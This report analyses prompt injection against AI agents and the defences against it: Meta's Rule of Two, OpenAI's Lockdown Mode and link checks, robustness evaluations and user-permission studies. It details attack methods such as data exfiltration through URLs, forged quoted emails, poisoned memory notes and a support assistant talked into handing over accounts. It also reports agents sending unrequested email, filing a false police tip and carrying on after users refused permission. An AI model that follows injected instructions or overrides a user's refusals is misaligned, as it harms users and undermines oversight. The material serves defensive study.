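The rule extends the lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, to injected instructions to delete files or make a payment. Meta intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

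### The email example

Meta's hypothetical Email-Bot summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them. Meta describes three ways to prevent the theft, and each makes the bot less useful.

The designer can let the bot read only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so spam never enters its context. The bot can still search the inbox and reply by itself, but it can't summarise a message from a new customer. The filter has to cover old mail too, since most inboxes are full of messages from strangers. The filter also fails if someone breaks into a trusted sender's mailbox, as may have happened to Marta's supplier.

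An email assistant without access to private data is harder to imagine. Meta suggests a test environment, where the bot reads spam and sends mail but has no access to a real inbox. That may be useful for trials, but the bot can't do any of the user's work there.

The bot can also keep its full view of the inbox but send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. As with Marta's assistant, unrestricted sending is the easiest property to give up, because the user loses little except unattended replies to outsiders. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. A fixed list of recipients avoids that problem, though it wouldn't stop leaks to colleagues on the list.

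### An agent for each permitted pair

Meta describes three more hypothetical agents. One is a travel assistant that reads the open web and holds the user's private details, so Meta restricts its actions. It can't make a reservation or pay a deposit until the user confirms. It also can't open a web address it has put together itself, because the address could contain stolen data.

The restriction on addresses is easy to get slightly wrong. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a similar restriction in Anthropic's Claude chat app, which could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and told the assistant to spell out the user's name by following them. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from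 the sequence of visits. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages.

Meta's research assistant reads any web page and fills in forms, so it gets no private data beyond the user's initial request. It runs in a sandboxed browser with no saved logins. It can't check the user's calendar, search their files or use a site that requires their account. Anything confidential in the request can still leak, so Meta would have the assistant tell the user how their data might be shared.

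The last agent writes and runs code on a company's internal systems, including live ones. Meta wants it to work with few interruptions, so a filter lets it read only material from trusted authors, and people review anything blocked by mistake. The agent therefore can't search public forums for an unfamiliar error message, as a programmer would. It could also do the most damage without an attacker, because it can change live systems unattended. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that designers still need to apply least privilege.

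An agent may change from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it starts by browsing the web without private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages stay in the agent's context. Meta mentions only disabling communication, but a hidden instruction in one of those pages could also make the agent overwrite internal records. Under Meta's definition, the agent should also lose the ability to change state.

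### Acting without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised the rule for covering more than data theft, but objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

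Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property about private data also includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without this property, such as one in a tight sandbox, can write and communicate freely, except with "any systems that matter" for its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the logical objection, since an agent that can reach only unimportant systems can do only unimportant damage. But the designer must still decide in advance which systems matter, and Ayzenberg's test covers only effects on the agent's user. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, it was browsing public pages and filling in a form, much like Meta's research assistant. It needed no private data or login, and the people harmed were not its user. No attacker was involved, but one could hide an instruction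 on a web page telling an agent to do the same thing.

### Files and memory that outlast a session

Meta treats a new session as a clean start because the context is empty. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. The answer matters because many agents save notes or memories for later sessions.

Suppose Marta's assistant reads supplier emails on Monday without access to the shared drive, and saves a summary to a notes file. A hidden paragraph in one email makes it write in the summary that Marta has agreed to send the rival's contract to a certain address. On Tuesday, a new session can access the drive and send email. It opens no outside mail, but it reads the notes. Each session's tools give it only two of the three properties, but the attacker's instruction has still reached a session that can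 carry it out.

Willison describes a similar attack that Håkon Måløy got to work in Microsoft Word, in which a document contains hidden instructions to Copilot. When someone uses the document as source material, Copilot may copy the instructions into the new document, which can then infect others even if the attacker's original is gone. Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days to work on a fix before he published, and by July 2026 no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

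A new session therefore helps only if it excludes what the old one wrote or treats it as untrusted. The author filter on Meta's coding agent could do this, provided it counts the supplier as an author of Monday's notes. Information-flow control can automate this tracking by labeling data by origin. However, an agent that reads outside mail every day will gradually make most of its own notes untrusted.

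### The Instagram takeovers

Seven months after Meta published the rule, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that they had defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. In a video the attackers released, one of them used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password.

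Willison (2026) thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, and he has a point, because the attackers hid nothing and just asked for access, but the Rule of Two still covers it. A message from a stranger who claims to own an account is an untrustworthy input, the account system is sensitive, and replacing the email address changes state. Meta had announced in March that the assistant could reset passwords and do other critical account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. That job required all three properties, so under the rule the assistant needed supervision.

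The one-time code proved only that the attackers could read their own email, though it may have looked like a form of validation. The attackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, and according to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped it. That code goes to the owner's phone, so it works as approval from the person who stands to lose the account. A confirmation box in the chat would have been useless because the attacker would have clicked it. Meta said it had resolved the problem and was securing the affected accounts.

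### Reasons to think injection can't be reliably stopped

The restrictions on Email-Bot and the other agents are justified only if attackers can still get past the model's resistance. When Meta published the rule, the best evidence that they could was *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), a paper by 14 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As Willison summarises it, they took 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking and attacked each one repeatedly, adjusting the attack after every failure. Most of the defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta recommends alongside the Rule of Two, fixed attacks succeeded in 26% of cases and adaptive ones in 94%. In a separate competition, 500 human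 participants defeated every defence.

Those results are out of date as a measure of how vulnerable agents are, because models have improved a great deal since. They are still a good reason to distrust any low estimate of vulnerability that comes from a fixed list of attacks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether an agent should act often depends on facts it can't check. For example, an email may ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. The agent should help if the approval is real, but otherwise the email is an attack. Their argument doesn't depend on the weaknesses of particular models.

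One experiment tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, which receive the email but not the user's request, could pick out emails that claimed authority. It used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, both emails announce that a supplier agreement is ready for sign-off. One adds that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

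They also gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2%. The rates for neutral emails were almost as high, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so the claim of authority explains little of this. The security training seems to have made the model more likely to send replies the user hadn't asked for.

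Their impossibility argument starts with two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has faked the same evidence. Any fixed policy must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *p* and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering either error rate raises the other by the same amount.

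The proof is valid but narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such a pair of situations always exists, and that an agent can escape the dilemma by asking the user or checking a record. In their strongest attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running the same model and revised them after each failure, with up to 15 tries in each of three parallel runs. The attacker got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. It usually forged an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The assistant can't tell that the quotation is fake, but ordinary software could check it against the mail server's record of what the user sent. So the argument is strongest against an agent that has no such software and nobody to ask, which is the kind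 of agent the Rule of Two prohibits.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar view. In December 2025 the Centre's David C described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges than it has tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he doubts they can fully fix it in a language model. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has. He says that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

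### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or a fraudulent payment. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

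None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, the equivalent mode in Codex, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Without a reviewer, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 19.03%.

The Claude models did almost as well without auto mode. Attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models, and a difference of two successful attacks is too small to show what the reviewer added.

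Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it to support a product decision, though keeping the scenarios from the company removes the most obvious way to bias the result. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't among those reported. Anthropic presents this as fair because every tested model faced unfamiliar attacks, but it also means that nobody had adjusted the attacks to the models that scored zero. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know*, about a public attack competition, reports that attacks which broke weaker models barely worked on stronger ones. Attacks developed against Opus 5 would probably work better than these did.

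The comparison with OpenAI also needs care because both companies' agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, which Anthropic says could change the results.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can establish

The result is good evidence that attacks of this kind rarely work on these models, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If every attempt were independent and had a 0.4% chance of success, all 720 would still fail about one time in 18. But the test contained only 72 different scenarios, each run ten times, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If 4% of all such scenarios worked every time, a sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in 19. The result is therefore better evidence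 of how often these 72 attacks work than of how many others might.

A low success rate per attempt can also add up. At 0.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some targets seem to resist however often the attacker tries. Even so, a model that looks very safe after one attempt looks unsafe after a hundred.

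For newer models, tests in which the attacker adapts are more informative. Digital Applied (2026) cites results from Anthropic's June system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is Anthropic's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for injections in outside content.

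*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the Mythos 5.1 system card, reports that the model is comparatively prone to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This fits the paired-email argument, because a forged approval would exploit that weakness. The finding comes from a general assessment of the model's behaviour rather than an injection test.

Some independent evidence also favours the optimists. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all failed, even though the agent ran on Opus 4.6, an older model than any in the Trajectory Labs results. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

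Meta's premise was that nobody could reliably stop prompt injection. The evidence still supports this, though less strongly than in 2025. A stray instruction on a web page is now unlikely to work against the best models, but companies can't be as confident about an attacker who targets them and keeps revising the attack. A company that expects such an attacker and one that doesn't may reasonably make different choices about an email assistant that reads everything and replies on its own.

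Security specialists have mostly kept to the stricter design. Specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise against giving any one component all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they want fixed software to check every tool call and a person to review high-impact actions, regardless of the system's confidence level.

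Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result and gave an example of an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could catch. The instructions for an outside software package tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before it runs the tests. This is a normal setup step, but the helper program is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on auto mode that also relied on the agent running a harmful file rather than obeying a hidden command. A model that refuses every injected instruction could still be fooled by either attack. If the agent had no access to confidential files, the helper program would have none to send.

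## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and what it switches off

When an agent has to work with confidential files, its designers can still block the routes by which data could leave. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT, takes this approach. The reasoning behind it resembles source-sink analysis, a traditional method in software security. In OpenAI's version for agents, an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

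For Marta's assistant, the supplier's email is a source and the tool that sends email is a sink. A tool that opens web pages can be both, because a page can contain hidden instructions and the address the tool requests can contain stolen text. A designer can interrupt an attack at either the source or the sink. Lockdown Mode blocks sinks because filters can't reliably recognise deceptive messages.

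### What the mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode on 13 February for business, education and healthcare customers. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI calls the limits deterministic, meaning that fixed software rules apply them whatever the model writes. Willison (2026) approved of this because an attacker who has fooled the model can't override a fixed rule by the same means.

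| What changes | Route out that this closes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages | A request to the attacker's site with stolen text in the address | Today's prices and news, and pages OpenAI hasn't stored |
| ChatGPT can't fetch web images and may not display images in ordinary answers | An image address containing stolen text, as in EchoLeak | Product photos and charts from websites |
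| Deep research is off | The searches and page visits of a long research run, as in the 2025 email attack | Long reports that draw on many sources |
| Agent mode is off | Forms and messages on live websites | Bookings, orders and form-filling |
| Users can't give network access to code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | A program that sends data out while it runs | Small apps that use live data |
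| ChatGPT can't download files for analysis | A download request with stolen text in the address | Analysis of online files, unless the user uploads them |
| Personal and self-serve Business accounts lose live app connections and conflicting write actions | A query or message that passes data to another service | Shopping agents and the Finances feature |

OpenAI describes the leaks through web addresses and images in detail. The other routes in the table follow from how each feature works.

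When ChatGPT opens a live page, the site's owner can read the requested address in the site's logs. Lockdown Mode prevents this by using stored copies from OpenAI's own cache, so no live request leaves the company's network. If an injection makes ChatGPT request an address containing Marta's contract price, the cache has no such page and the attacker learns nothing. However, results may be old or missing.

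OpenAI also offers this trade-off separately. Its *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a search setting for organisations with stricter data-handling rules. According to the help text quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, ChatGPT can't retrieve a page missing from the index or cache.

In February OpenAI said that most users did not need Lockdown Mode, and that it was designed for a small group such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. There seems to be no published figure for how many people have turned it on. The "millions" in the title of Jungco's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* are people who could use it.

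### What the mode leaves alone

Prompt injections can still enter the context when Lockdown Mode is on. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that one could arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Marta's summary could give a false bank account for the supplier, and she could then send the money to it herself.

The mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and that chat may have access to private details that ChatGPT remembered from a locked one. Turning the mode off partway through a chat is even riskier. If Marta has already uploaded her contract, it stays in the context, and ChatGPT regains the features that could send it out.

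Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex, which has its own settings. A programmer can therefore use ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode and a Codex agent with internet access on the same account.

It is less clear whether Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's newer agent for long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says that the old agent mode is no longer available and directs users to Work. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work* says that Work can run code with internet access and operate a browser, and data could leave through either. Yet in early December 2026 the Lockdown Mode help page still listed agent mode as disabled and did not mention Work. An organisation that relies on Lockdown Mode should check what its members can do in Work before assuming that the same limits apply.

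### Apps and the risk of visible writing

In a managed workspace, where an employer administers the accounts, the administrator chooses which apps members in Lockdown Mode may use, and which actions within them. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, because some important work depends on them. To set these limits, the administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. The role's restrictions still apply to someone whose other roles would give them more access.

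To help with these choices, OpenAI sorts app permissions into high and medium risk. It has no low category:

- High risk covers any reading or writing in an app the organisation doesn't trust, and writing in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result.
- Medium risk covers reading from a trusted app, writing in a trusted app where only trusted people can see the result, and searching material that an administrator has already indexed. OpenAI considers the writing riskier than the reading.

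Suppose an injection has taken control of Marta's assistant. If the assistant reads her contract from a trusted drive, the text enters its context, but the attacker still doesn't have it. If the assistant then writes the contract price in a comment on an order sheet that the supplier can open, the price has reached an outsider. The app has worked as intended, and the comment may look like ordinary work. Reading is still a risk because it supplies secrets that another action could leak. In an untrusted app, even reading can leak data, because the app's operator receives the query.

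In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that connectors using synced data carried a lower risk, because OpenAI already held a copy and queries didn't trigger live requests. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for 16 October announce the retirement of synced connectors managed by administrators, and direct customers to real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. Some administrators can now limit which content those apps can reach, but the change probably pushes some workspaces using Lockdown Mode towards live access they had avoided.

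### The link check

By default, ChatGPT has a narrower protection than Lockdown Mode, called Safe Url, against leaks through web addresses. It applies whether or not a page looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the software checks whether an address was already public before the agent tries to open it.

Suppose Marta pays €950 per cubic metre for oak. A hidden instruction on a price-comparison page tells ChatGPT to open `oakprices.example/today?paid=950`. The part after the question mark would give the site's owner her price. The check then runs as follows:

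1. ChatGPT requests the address, and the software holds the request.
2. The software compares the complete address with an index of public web addresses. OpenAI's crawler compiles this index by scanning public pages, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
3. The plain page, `oakprices.example/today`, is in the index, so ChatGPT could have opened it automatically. The version with Marta's price is new, so it fails the check.
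4. The software either tells ChatGPT to try another source or shows Marta a warning. The warning displays the address and says that it may include information from her conversation. Nothing goes to the site unless she opens the link.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites, even though one would be simpler. A trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, much as the approved Microsoft service passed on data in EchoLeak. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people who see too many warnings start clicking through them.

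The check has a long history of gaps. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he told OpenAI in early 2023 about data leaks through web addresses. OpenAI added the first version of the check that December. He later found ways around it and found that the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone didn't use it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

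An agent can still leak private information through the order in which it opens public addresses, as in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would slow the leak but not stop it. Lockdown Mode prevents the leak more completely because the attacker's site receives no visits.

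OpenAI uses a similar rule for other data transfers. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. Apps built in Canvas run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. In Lockdown Mode, users can't approve network access for Canvas code. This makes the mode more rigid, but it also means an attacker can't trick a user into granting that access.

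Willison concluded from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data from a determined attacker. That seems right, although even by default the model refuses most known attacks, and the link check would stop the simplest leaks from those it does not refuse.

### Logged-out browsing, Watch Mode and risk labels

OpenAI has also offered limits that apply to one browsing task at a time. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, its Atlas browser had a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the user's saved cookies and could not enter an account without specific approval. This reduced the private data the agent could reach but left the live web open, whereas Lockdown Mode does the reverse. The logged-out mode suited holiday research but not checking an order on a supplier's customer portal. In a statement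 that Willison reproduces, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommended logged-in browsing only for narrow tasks, such as filling a shopping cart, on very trusted sites.

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. Its functions moved to several other products, including a cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser can't sign in to sites or make payments at launch, and it should ask for confirmation before making a commitment or doing something hard to undo. But it can combine public pages with information from connected apps, such as by finding a parcel number in the user's email and entering it on a tracking site. The browser may therefore handle private data even without logins, so the user has to check the connected apps as well.

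Watch Mode was for sites where the agent needed a login, such as a bank. It alerted the user that the site was sensitive and made them keep the tab active while the agent worked. OpenAI explained in 2025 that the agent paused if the user switched to another tab. The software could detect that the tab was open, but not whether anyone was reading it. Watch Mode did not remove any of the agent's capabilities, so it depended on the user noticing a bad step in time to stop it.

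Elevated Risk labels mark features whose dangers the industry has not yet fully dealt with, most often prompt injection, but they don't restrict those features. A developer who turns on internet access in Codex, for example, sees the label with an explanation of what will change and when the access is appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, letting an app take all supported actions without asking also carries elevated risk. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* adds that the company offers labelled features outside its standard warranties, so a customer who turns one on also accepts some of the risk contractually. OpenAI may remove a label once safeguards improve.

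### Checking a contract against market prices

Marta wants to know whether the supplier's 4% rise matches the market, so she uploads her contract and asks ChatGPT to compare it with current oak prices.

With Lockdown Mode off, ChatGPT reads the contract, searches the live web and opens several price pages. It can also show Marta a chart from a trade site, or run deep research if she wants a longer report. One page contains the hidden instruction to send her price to `oakprices.example`. The model will probably ignore it. If it doesn't, the link check should catch the new address, and Marta may have to decide whether to open it. An attacker who uses a sequence of public addresses might still learn something.

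With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads the contract just as well, but it compares the terms with prices OpenAI has stored. If the newest copy is two months old and the market has moved since, the answer may be wrong. The stored page may also contain the hidden instruction. Lockdown Mode would stop ChatGPT from sending the price to the attacker, but not from telling Marta that oak had risen by 6% if the attacker wanted to influence the negotiation instead.

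Marta can recover most of the lost usefulness with a little work. She can download this week's price list herself and upload it next to the contract, or she can open a separate chat with the mode off, ask only for current oak prices, and paste the figures into the locked chat. The unlocked chat never receives the contract, though she should make sure that its memory and connected apps don't supply the contract's details. This follows the logic of Meta's Rule of Two, with Marta moving the prices between the chats herself. She should still check the figures against their source, since separating the chats doesn't protect her from a false price.

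## How agents ask for permission and what people approve

Unlike Lockdown Mode, which protects data by switching features off, human approval could let Marta's assistant keep access to both her contract and the live web. How well this protects her depends on what she approves, and in several studies from 2026 people approved a lot that they had never asked for.

### The approval cycle

Suppose Marta asks her agent to answer the supplier's email. The harness holds the call that would send the message, as it does at any enforced stop, and shows Marta a description of the action and a few buttons. If she allows it, the message goes out and the agent continues.

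Besides approving a single action, a user may be able to allow the same kind of action for the rest of the session or permanently. Users can easily misjudge how much these broader approvals allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt that Codex displayed when a user wanted to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a long line of code and offered the option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a general command for editing files. A user who chose that option to make one small change could also have been approving later edits to other files.

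If Marta refuses, the harness passes the refusal to the model, which usually looks for another way to finish the task. Often she wants it to. If she won't let the assistant open her bank statements, it may find the payment date in an email instead. But a refusal can also mean that she objects to the whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to separate the two meanings, so that users can say either "don't read my password file" or "don't try anything that needs my password".

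### Actions, plans and rules

Approving each action gives a person the most control and takes the most time. Some agents can instead present a plan, which lets the user approve many steps at once and spot a wrong direction early. But a plan is only text, and the agent can depart from it unless the harness enforces it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Marta would see her assistant's plan before the assistant had opened the supplier's email, so the plan couldn't warn her about anything the hidden paragraph might make the assistant do.

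A person can also check the agent's work at chosen points during a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a method for placing these checks where they should save the most time, since an early mistake that nobody notices can force the agent to start again. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, 81% preferred this to confirming only at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. The test was about efficiency, so we can't conclude from it whether people would catch a dangerous action.

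The third option is to write rules in advance that allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes how Claude Code adds rules for particular tools to a general mode. A rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Such rules don't depend on Marta's attention when a request arrives, but they have to fit cases she hasn't seen yet. Forbidding all outside email would stop the assistant from answering her supplier, but allowing it would also let the assistant follow instructions in the hidden paragraph to send email.

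### Five commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research proposals with five products: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Agent mode had no permissions to grant. In late May and early June, the researchers gave most of the products access to a test Gmail account or a folder, tried tasks under each permission setting, then withdrew access and checked whether it was really gone.

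The researchers found that the products tended either to ask the user for approval very often or to let a model decide, with the user having little say in how. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance, though OpenAI's app permissions now allow this. ChatGPT's agent mode, since retired, opened Gmail in its remote browser without any of the permissions that the ordinary chat needed.

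The most troubling finding is that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when drafts were set to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm because nobody receives it, but the setting didn't work as labeled, and users could rule out exceptions only by blocking the tool altogether.

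In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder once a user had granted it, and reopened sessions still had that access. Codex was clearer about when a model made the decisions. Its automatic reviewer was off by default, and users could switch it on or off at any time, but only for all of a session's tools at once.

The research proposals had gaps too. Michael and Roesner checked whether each one required little effort from the user, defined its rules precisely, and enforced them with fixed software rather than a model. Every proposal addressed at least one of these goals, but none fully achieved all three. Microsoft's Prudentia, in which people endorse data instead of actions, came close but still relied heavily on asking the user. Most of the products let users change or withdraw a permission later, but only six of the 21 proposals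 clearly did. The findings about the products describe them as of mid-2026 and are based on outside observation, since the researchers had no access to the companies' code.

### An experiment with user-written rules

Rules might spare people constant prompting, at least if they write good ones. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The study recruited US adults from outside the software industry through a paid testing service on 4 and 5 August, and Yan analysed the results of 113 of them.

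Everyone supervised the same scripted assistant through an imaginary day of 18 actions. It sorted out an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and wrapped up the trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three systems:

- In the first group, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
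- In the second, an automatic reviewer handled some of the actions for 44 people. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight of the necessary ones and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, 35 people began by writing four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

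The people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with the automatic reviewer blocked 53.9%, and the rule writers blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with the automatic reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had registered the outcomes and the analysis in advance.

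Nearly all necessary actions still went ahead in the first two groups, and completion was also high among the rule writers. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but writing them took time, and Yan couldn't show that they saved time overall.

The rules stopped so little because people seldom used them to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sends the decision back to a prompt, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The rule writers were also more willing to approve prompts than the other groups. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in their group, they had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 had run under "allow" rules.

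The approval rates for the seven actions come from an exploratory part of the analysis:

| Overreach action | Judged every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
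| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column exaggerates the difference. Rule writers saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so the column leaves out many of those most opposed to an action, who had chosen "never". For private messages, 19 of all 35 rule writers (54%) let the assistant read them, either at the prompt or through an "allow" rule. That is still well above the 35% in the first group, but the difference is half the gap in the table.

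The airport call is unusual because almost everybody approved it. Most people probably saw it as a helpful extra, so it seems harsh to count those approvals as a failure of oversight. The pattern holds without it, with overall rates of 32%, 40% and 61%.

### What the experiment can't show

Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so nobody knows why the rule writers approved more. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because they saw fewer prompts than the first group. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already made the important decisions. The three systems also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

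The groups weren't fully random either. Yan first assigned people to all three at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone. The original random sample had only 16 rule writers, but they still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the first group, so the result didn't depend on the late recruits.

A bigger worry is that the assistant handled no real money or messages, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. People might write stricter rules for their own bank account, or revise their rules after a bad experience.

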